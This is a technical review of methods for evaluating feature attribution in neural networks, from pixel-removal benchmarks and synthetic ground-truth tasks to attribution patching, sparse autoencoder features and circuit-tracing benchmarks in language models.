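The main experiment covered 18 ways of scoring pixels on three photograph collections, with five networks per setting, or 2,700 training runs. These are the ImageNet results with 90% of the pixels removed:

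| Ranking | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% |
| Gradient | 66.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% |
| VarGrad | 10.4% |

The standard methods did worse than random when their scores were ranked with the signs kept, which put strongly negative scores last. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores before ranking, the same methods did slightly better than random.

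SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the gradients over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why these two did so well, but observed that both seemed to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels. A network can often fill in a scattered pixel from its neighbors, so the shape of the removed area may matter as much as its content. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR is persistently biased toward blurry maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that smoothing its own method's maps was enough to match Grad-CAM's ROAR results.

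Retraining does not solve the problem with empty features. If removed pixels are filled with black, removing empty ones leaves the dataset unchanged, while following any map that ranks active pixels first blanks the average digit after 19% of the pixels. If the fill is the average brightness, the same map leaves a gray digit on a black background, which a retrained network could presumably read. The map could therefore get the best possible result or a very poor one, depending on the fill. Srinivas and Fleuret raise a related objection, that the new network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels or from features the original network ignored.

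### Tasks with known answers

If researchers know what a network uses, they can check an attribution map directly. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, built the SMERF benchmark for this purpose. Its images are sparse. Each is 64 × 64 pixels and black except for up to three white objects in random places: a letter A or B, a 10 × 10 box and a 4 × 4 box. The task has seven versions, each with a different rule for the label. In a simple version, the label is 1 if the large box is present. In a complex one, the label depends on the large box if the small box is present, and on the letter if it is not.

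The researchers trained a convolutional network on each version and checked that it followed the rule by testing it on new images that differed in a single object. They measured the share of the total attribution that fell on the relevant objects and counted more than half as a success.

On the simple tasks, every method averaged above one half except the gradient, SmoothGrad, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule was the only method to succeed on every combination of objects in both simple tasks. On the five complex tasks, only one version of LRP succeeded on every combination, and it did so on only one task. Integrated gradients highlighted nearly every object whatever the rule was, so a user could not have inferred the rule from the map.

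Part of the gap between methods on the simple tasks may come from the black background. Methods that multiply by the input give black pixels a score of zero, while the gradient can give them nonzero scores. On an image with only the two boxes, random numbers multiplied by the image would put about 86% (100/116) of their total on the large box because of its size. That would count as a success wherever the large box determines the label. This effect of size is also consistent with what Kim and colleagues observed in integrated gradients maps, where the large box looked most important even when the network ignored it. When they replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst-case result was well below one half, even on the simple tasks.

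Training on artificial data does not fully determine what a network uses. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, give an example of a network that was right every time but relied only on objects near the edge of the image, although the designers had meant the object in the center to count as well. They therefore set the weights by hand. Their main network finds the color that covers the most pixels. To detect an intensity of exactly N, it computes

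I_N(x) = ReLU(I_>N−1(x) − I_>N(x)), where I_>i(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

It combines three such detectors to recognize a color and then counts the matching pixels. Every pixel in a colored patch matters equally, and the background does not matter.

The background color is (20, 20, 20) on a scale of 0 to 255, which is nearly black. Integrated gradients failed the test with a black baseline and passed with the true background color as the baseline. With the black baseline, every background pixel changes from 0 to 20 along the path and can receive a nonzero score. The hand-built detectors stop responding when the intensity is off by one unit, so a method that fails here may still work on a smoother, trained network.

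Zhang and colleagues also used the known answer to evaluate the removal tests. They ranked attribution methods by deletion or insertion and compared each ranking with the true one. In one version of the network, unfamiliar colors trigger arbitrary responses, as they might in a trained network.

| Test | Rank correlation with the truth, arbitrary responses | Without arbitrary responses |
|---|---|---|
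| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |

An insertion test on the network with arbitrary responses was thus useless for choosing a method. Even without those responses, the agreement was moderate.

Recent benchmarks for tabular data mostly use dense columns. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) uses data on bicycle rentals, California housing and wine quality, and replaces the top-scoring 20% of features with their training means. The features are standardized, so their means are 0, and a zero baseline for integrated gradients would match the replacement values. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compares gradient × input and integrated gradients with other methods on controlled data, but converts all scores to absolute values, so it cannot detect attributions with the wrong sign. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*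 (2026) criticizes some tabular benchmarks for providing only one list of important features for the whole dataset, which cannot be used to check the explanation of a single prediction.

### Mutations that change the prediction

Real DNA sequences are sparse inputs that can provide partly known answers. Ozbulak, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Mutations to Evaluate Interpretability of Neural Networks on Genomic Data*, used a network that recognizes where a cell starts translating a gene into protein. They took 1,195 correctly recognized sequences of 203 letters and made every possible single-letter change outside the start signal. The network no longer recognized the start site in 18,682 of the 717,000 mutants. The researchers then checked whether the highest score in each of these mutants fell on the mutated codon, the group of three letters that contains the mutation. For mutations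 in the Kozak sequence, a short pattern around the start, a hit anywhere in that pattern counted.

| Mutation | Integrated gradients | LRP | DeepLIFT | Guided backpropagation | DeconvNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 44.3% | 45.1% | 41.9% | 42.0% | 27.8% |
| In the Kozak sequence | 46.0% | 46.7% | 32.8% | 37.4% | 27.2% |
| Creates a stop codon | 96.5% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 96.6% | 60.2% |
| Other, after the start | 3.6% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

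A stop codon marks the end of a protein, so a premature one is strong evidence against a real start site. Most methods found premature stop codons almost every time. On the other mutations after the start, they did little better than choosing a position at random, which would find the right codon about 1.5% of the time.

Ozbulak and colleagues ask why the methods fail there and suggest comparing networks of different accuracy. But many of these maps may be correct. If a sequence was only just above the threshold, a weak mutation could change the decision even though another part of the sequence contributed far more to the output and should get the largest score. A mutation may also work by removing a helpful letter. That letter's entry in the input is then zero, so integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline must give it a score of zero.

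The network had an advantage over most DNA networks because it was trained on sequences with empty positions. The researchers had replaced some letters with four zeros during training to improve its accuracy.

### What complete methods cannot guarantee

Test failures on particular networks leave room for hope that a better choice of settings would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that, for one common kind of question, a whole class of methods cannot offer a guarantee. The question is how the output would respond if one feature moved within a range of ±δ around its current value. A rejected loan applicant might ask, for example, whether a slightly higher income would help. The theorem assumes that:

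- The method satisfies completeness.
- The method is linear in the sense that, if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature's score depends only on its own function.
- The feature can vary continuously, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range in question.
- The model could be any member of a class rich enough to combine the behavior in question inside the range with a piecewise linear function outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size qualify.

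Integrated gradients meets the conditions on the method. So does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the others. Suppose a user wants to tell two behaviors apart, such as "rises with income" and "falls with income", from the attribution alone. Let specificity be the probability of correctly recognizing the one behavior, and sensitivity the probability of correctly recognizing the other, each for the least favorable model. Whatever rule the user applies,

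specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Flipping a coin achieves equality, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

Two models with one feature each show why. The baseline is 0 and the input is 1. Model A computes x. Model B's output rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9, then follows 2 − x. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness forces a score of 1 in both cases. But a small increase in x from 1 raises A's output and lowers B's.

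The theorem covers the worst case, and the methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and compared the attributions with what happened when they varied a feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing almost everywhere. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a linear model to outputs near the input, sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on the three image datasets, which included MNIST. This is unsurprising for integrated gradients on MNIST, because the experiment sampled individual pixels and most of them are black.

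The theorem does not apply in several cases. The gradient gives the correct answer for a small enough change, provided the gradient exists. All the common methods work if the model is linear. The theorem also does not apply to questions about the baseline itself, such as how far the output has moved from it.

On-off features, such as those in one-hot inputs, are a partial exception. A feature that can only be 0 or 1 has no range of nearby values to consider. In a model with just one such feature and a baseline of 0, the score f(1) − f(0) is exactly the effect of switching it off. When features interact, the score can differ from that effect. In the earlier spam filter, integrated gradients gives each suspicious word a score of ½, although removing only one of them changes nothing. Bilodeau and colleagues say that their proof extends to discrete features with more than a few values, which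 would cover many word counts.

The most dependable escape is to query the model. Suppose the output changes by at most L per unit of the feature. Then n random trials within the range detect an effect of size ε with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials find it 92% of the time. Far more trials are needed when features have to change together. For ten features, the researchers estimate that a probability above 90% requires roughly 20,000 trials.

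Srinivas and Fleuret prove that no map can be complete and also depend only on the linear piece that contains the input. Even a linear model of D features has D weights and a bias, while a map has only D numbers. In one of their examples, the model computes 3x1 + x2 near both (4, 4) and (1.5, 1.5), but integrated gradients gives (10, 6) at the first and (2.5, 3.5) at the second, because the path crosses a region with other slopes. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a computer-checked proof that no ranking of collinear features, which rise and fall together, can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof assumes that there are equally good models that use such features differently, as two retrained filters might weight "Hong" and "Kong" differently. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes scoring groups of features instead, and proves a positive result for them.

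### Removing pieces in chess and Go

A chess position is a natural place to query the model, because removing a piece is a whole step from 1 to 0. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, do this with a method called SARFA, which takes no gradient and needs only the program's value for each possible move. It removes one piece at a time and asks two things. Δp is the drop in the softmax probability of the chosen move, which shows whether the piece matters to that move in particular. D measures how much the relative probabilities of the other moves change (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and K = 1/(1 + D) is close to 1 if they hardly change. The score of the piece is the harmonic mean

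S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

If removing a piece lowers the move's probability by 0.6 and barely disturbs the other moves, so that K = 0.8, the score is 0.69. If the removal also disturbs the other moves, so that K = 0.2, the score falls to 0.3. A queen whose loss hurts every move equally gets a low score because Δp is small. Empty squares get no score, so the method can't measure the importance of a missing piece.

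Puri and colleagues judged the maps in three ways. Three expert players marked the important pieces in 100 chess puzzles, and SARFA matched their majority vote better than two earlier methods that also alter the input. For Go, they discuss one position, in which SARFA highlighted the white stones that Black was trying to capture and the black stones around them. They also gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 club-level players:

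| Map shown with the puzzle | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 78 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67 seconds |
| Greydanus et al. | 40.8% | 71 seconds |
| Iyer et al. | 24.6% | 102 seconds |

Puri and colleagues describe the maps of Iyer et al. as marginally better than no map, which contradicts these figures, where a poor map was worse than none. The study also does not establish that SARFA's maps are faithful. The program had already found its move, so a map of the pieces behind that move hints at the solution. The experts' marks show which pieces matter to people, and the program might have relied on others. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) warn that faithfulness and plausibility do not necessarily go together.

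### Do attributions help people find faults?

Developers mostly want attribution maps to help them catch a network's mistakes, and the evidence that maps do this is mixed. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a large experiment in which people used maps in three situations. The maps helped them detect a biased classifier and learn a classification strategy they did not know, but none of the tested methods helped them understand a network's failures. The complexity of the maps explained little of this. The thesis suggests that a map shows which parts of an input a network uses but not what it detects there.

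In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated gradient maps of clothing pictures and small photographs. They scored how sufficient each explanation was and whether it made them trust the classification. Neither rating measures whether someone can spot a faulty network, and a good map of a faulty network should lower trust. Dembinsky and colleagues cite evidence that people more readily trust predictions that come with an explanation, often without examining the explanation carefully.

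Maps have exposed real faults when researchers looked at many of them together. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes a technique that clusters the maps of a whole dataset and picks out unusual groups. The technique revealed that a classifier recognized horses partly by photographers' watermarks. Someone still has to decide whether an unusual group reflects a fault or a legitimate strategy. Maps can also raise false alarms. *Feature salience* (2026) concludes from experiments with watermarks and image lightness that explanations depend more on what stands out in an image than on what is informative for the task.

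An error caused by a missing feature is harder to detect. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers added a patch to training images of sheep, and the network learned to recognize sheep by the patch. It then often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM could not reveal the cause because these images had no patch to highlight. The researchers found the cause by tracing the predictions back to the training images. Expected gradients, which uses training images as baselines, could in principle give the missing patch a score, but the researchers did not test that method.

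## Attribution to sparse features inside language models

Attribution methods can score activations inside a network as well as inputs, because the later layers compute the output from those activations. In language models, researchers use these methods to find the components behind a behavior, such as neurons or attention heads, which move information between token positions. The formulas are the same, except that an activation replaces the input and the baseline is usually that activation's value on a second prompt.

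Activation patching is the reference measurement. For example, a model should continue the clean prompt "The teacher" with "is" and the corrupted prompt "The teachers" with "are". The researcher runs the clean prompt, replaces one component's activation with its value from the corrupted prompt, and records the change in a metric such as the logit difference between "is" and "are". Every component needs its own forward pass. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neurons to test in the model Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt in *AtP*, counting each neuron once per token.

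### Attribution patching

Let a be an activation on the clean prompt, a′ its value on the corrupted prompt, and M the metric as a function of this activation alone. A Taylor expansion around a gives

M(a′) − M(a) = (a′ − a) · ∇M(a) + ½ (a′ − a)ᵀ H (a′ − a) + …

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the first term, the change in activation times the gradient. Two forward passes and one backward pass then give estimates for all components at once.

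The estimate fails when a softmax is saturated. Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two tokens, and the metric is the weight on one of them. This weight is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the difference between the tokens' scores. On the clean prompt s is 6 and the weight is 0.998. On the corrupted prompt s is −2 and the weight is 0.119, so the true effect of the swap is −0.88. Attribution patching multiplies the change in s, −8, by the slope at s = 6, which is only 0.0025, and predicts an effect of −0.02.

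Kramár and colleagues avoid this error by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the layers after it. In the example, this gives the correct value of −0.88. For all heads combined, the method adds less computation than two forward passes.

Their method, AtP*, also addresses cancellation. A component's direct effect on the output can have the opposite sign to its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% gives 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true total. AtP* blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates, so that the two effects no longer cancel in every estimate. This takes one backward pass per layer. The correction helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because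 the cancellation usually depends on the prompt.

Kramár and colleagues care most about false negatives, which are components that wrongly score near zero. Researchers can check the highest-scoring components by patching them, but finding false negatives this way would require patching every component. So they also patch random groups of the low-scoring components to estimate how large a missed effect could be.

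### Averaging the gradient between two prompts

Integrated gradients is a more general remedy for saturation. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) applies it to the connections between components, called edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input. The paper's version, EAP-IG, averages that gradient over five blends of the two prompts' token embeddings.

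EAP-IG lacks the completeness of integrated gradients. A straight line between embeddings becomes a curve in later layers, so the average gradient times the total change in an activation doesn't always equal the change in the metric. But EAP-IG can use metrics for which EAP is useless, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's normal output. On the clean prompt this divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero and EAP gives every edge a score of zero.

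Hanna and colleagues compared both methods with true patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges. On every task, EAP-IG's scores correlated above 0.8 with the true effects, and more strongly than EAP's did. But its errors were not consistently smaller, and its ranking of all the edges matched the true ranking less closely than EAP's. It was generally better only at identifying roughly the top 50 edges.

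Those edges matter most for finding a circuit, a small part of the network that preserves a behavior when everything outside it runs on corrupted activations. A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the behavior it preserves. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits preserved none of the behavior until they contained 1,000 edges, while EAP-IG correctly gave a high score to an essential edge from the embeddings to the first fully connected layer. On a task where the model must identify which of two people receives an object, both methods leveled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits based on true patching exceeded 0.8.

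### Corrections from 2026

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, which requires one more backward pass. They found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change, and that the curvature at the component itself hardly predicts it. For large changes, they divide the swap into several steps and apply the correction at each. In the softmax example, the methods give these estimates:

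| Method | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| True patching | −0.88 |
| Attribution patching | −0.02 |
| With the second-order term | −0.10 |
| Integrated gradients, five steps | −0.78 |
| Second-order, five steps | −0.92 |

The next table shows the average error in real models for the five attention heads or neurons with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. "Names" is the task with two people, and "facts" is the task of recalling facts.

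| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Too costly |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |

A single correction can overshoot, as it did in Pythia-410M. The last row is harder to explain. Integrated gradients here follows the patched activation itself, so both multi-step methods should approach the true effect with enough steps. They agree with each other but are still about 40% off, which suggests that curvature is not the main cause of that error.

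In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) instead learn the errors from true patching. On a single prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign, so the researchers patch a small sample of components, add the median error to all the other estimates, and use the rest of the budget to check the highest scores. For Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the whole budget to check high scores. Errors also recur across prompts of the same task. Corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in average effects on factual recall by 75% to 79%, but it takes up to a few thousand prompts to save as much compute as learning the corrections used.

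### Sparse autoencoder features

A single neuron can respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers look for units that are easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, rewrites an activation vector x as

x = Σ_i f_i(x) · v_i + b + ε(x)

Each v_i is a learned direction, f_i(x) measures how strongly feature i is present, b is a constant, and ε(x) is the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. Training penalizes the reconstruction error and the total activity of the features, so only a few features are active at a time.

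In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the small language model Pythia-70M. Each SAE had 32,768 features, 64 for each of the model's 512 dimensions. On average, between 3 and 215 of these features were active, depending on the layer. More than 99% of the values are therefore zero, as in a word-count vector, so attribution to SAE features has several of the same problems as attribution to other sparse inputs.

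**Absent features.** For a single prompt, Marks and colleagues use a baseline of zero, so a feature that is off gets no score. If the model answers "is" after "The teacher" because a feature for plural nouns is off, the attribution misses this. The feature is on for "The teachers", so using that as a second prompt can give it a score.

**Noisy slopes.** By the chain rule, the slope of the metric with respect to feature i is

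∂M/∂f_i = ∇_x M · v_i

which is usually nonzero even if the feature is off. Kramár and colleagues suggest using gradients to find inactive features that would have a large effect if switched on. But 32,768 directions can't all be perpendicular in 512 dimensions. If they were random, the largest slope would still be almost a fifth of the gradient's length by chance. A feature that never activates during training has a further problem, because the reconstruction error gives its direction no updates, just as the toy model's x4 gets none. Marks and colleagues periodically reset features that had stopped activating.

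**Thresholds.** A feature turns on only when its input exceeds a threshold, and its gradient is zero below that threshold. An attribution that traces effects from earlier layers through features therefore misses features that are nearly active.

Attribution patching can be very accurate for features that change between the two prompts. Zhang and Wang tested about 2,500 features in each of two layers of GPT-2 small and found that its estimates had correlations of 0.9999 and 0.9996 with the true effects. Swapping one feature changes only a small part of the activation, so a linear estimate works well. Adding the second-order term reduced the already small error by more than 80%. The test included only features with a measurable true effect, so it does not show the effect of switching on a feature that was off in both prompts.

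Marks and colleagues also found that attribution patching was mostly accurate, but that it underestimated effects in the first fully connected layer and the early layers of the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output). Integrated gradients with ten steps improved these estimates considerably. The formula printed in their paper sums the ten gradients without dividing by ten, which would make every score ten times too large.

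The paper then uses the scores to repair a classifier that had learned to tell professors from nurses by gender. A person looked at the highest-scoring features and removed those related to gender. Accuracy on balanced data rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and to 93.1% after retraining the last step. This is good evidence that the scores can help find a fault, at least when the spurious cue is present in the text.

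### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, present a method from the AI company Anthropic that removes most of the nonlinearity before computing attributions. They replace the model's fully connected layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE whose sparse features predict those layers' outputs. For the prompt under study, they also hold the attention weights and the denominators used in normalization at their observed values. The input h_t to a feature t, before its threshold, is then a sum of contributions from earlier nodes:

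h_t = Σ_s a_s · w_(s→t)

Here a_s is the activation of node s and w_(s→t) is the gradient of h_t with respect to a_s. These contributions are the edges of an attribution graph. Because the function is linear, activation × gradient divides h_t exactly among the source nodes, and integrated gradients would add nothing. The graph includes a feature only if it is active, which leaves about a hundred per token position out of as many as 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

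When attention is frozen, the graph shows what information a head moved from a token but not why the head attended to that token. In the softmax example, the attention scores would receive no attribution, although changing them alters the weight by 0.88. When a model completed an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acted mainly through attention.

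Even with the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model, the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, though these excluded the easiest cases. The graphs therefore include error nodes, which make up the difference on each prompt but are themselves unexplained. This makes the outputs match exactly, but the mechanisms may still differ. When the researchers changed features to check this, the effects were generally consistent with the graphs, with some deviations.

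Later in 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues) added part of what freezing had left out. An attention score before the softmax is a dot product of two vectors, one from each token position. If both vectors are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, which can show why a head attended where it did.

### Benchmark results

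*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods by the circuits they find. It measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and computes the area between the faithfulness curve and 1, so the best score is 0.

| Task and model | Random | True edge patching | EAP | EAP-IG, blended inputs | EAP-IG, blended activations |
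|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Names, Qwen-2.5 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | – | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | – | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Average of all 11 combinations | 0.72 | – | 0.075 | 0.068 | 0.095 |

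Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended inputs performs best on average. On this measure, plain EAP would be slightly ahead if one combination, Qwen-2.5 on the names task, were excluded.

True patching did poorly on Qwen-2.5 even though it measures each edge's effect exactly. The researchers ran it on fewer examples because it is slow. It also tests edges one at a time, whereas isolating a circuit removes many edges together, so even perfect estimates of single effects may not produce the best circuit.

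Newer methods have improved on these scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a competition based on the benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well. Zhang and Wang's five-step correction beat both EAP and EAP-IG with blended inputs in five of six settings. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports good results on Llama 3.1 with RelP, which replaces the gradient with rules adapted from layer-wise relevance propagation.

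The benchmark also tests whether SAE features are better units than neurons. Researchers select the units that seem to carry a concept, such as the answer to a question. They then replace those units' values with values from another prompt and check whether the output changes as predicted. When the concept was the answer to an easier science question, this worked in Gemma-2 70% of the time with SAE features and 82% with neurons, averaged over layers. Accurate attributions to SAE features therefore don't guarantee that those features match the concepts the model uses.
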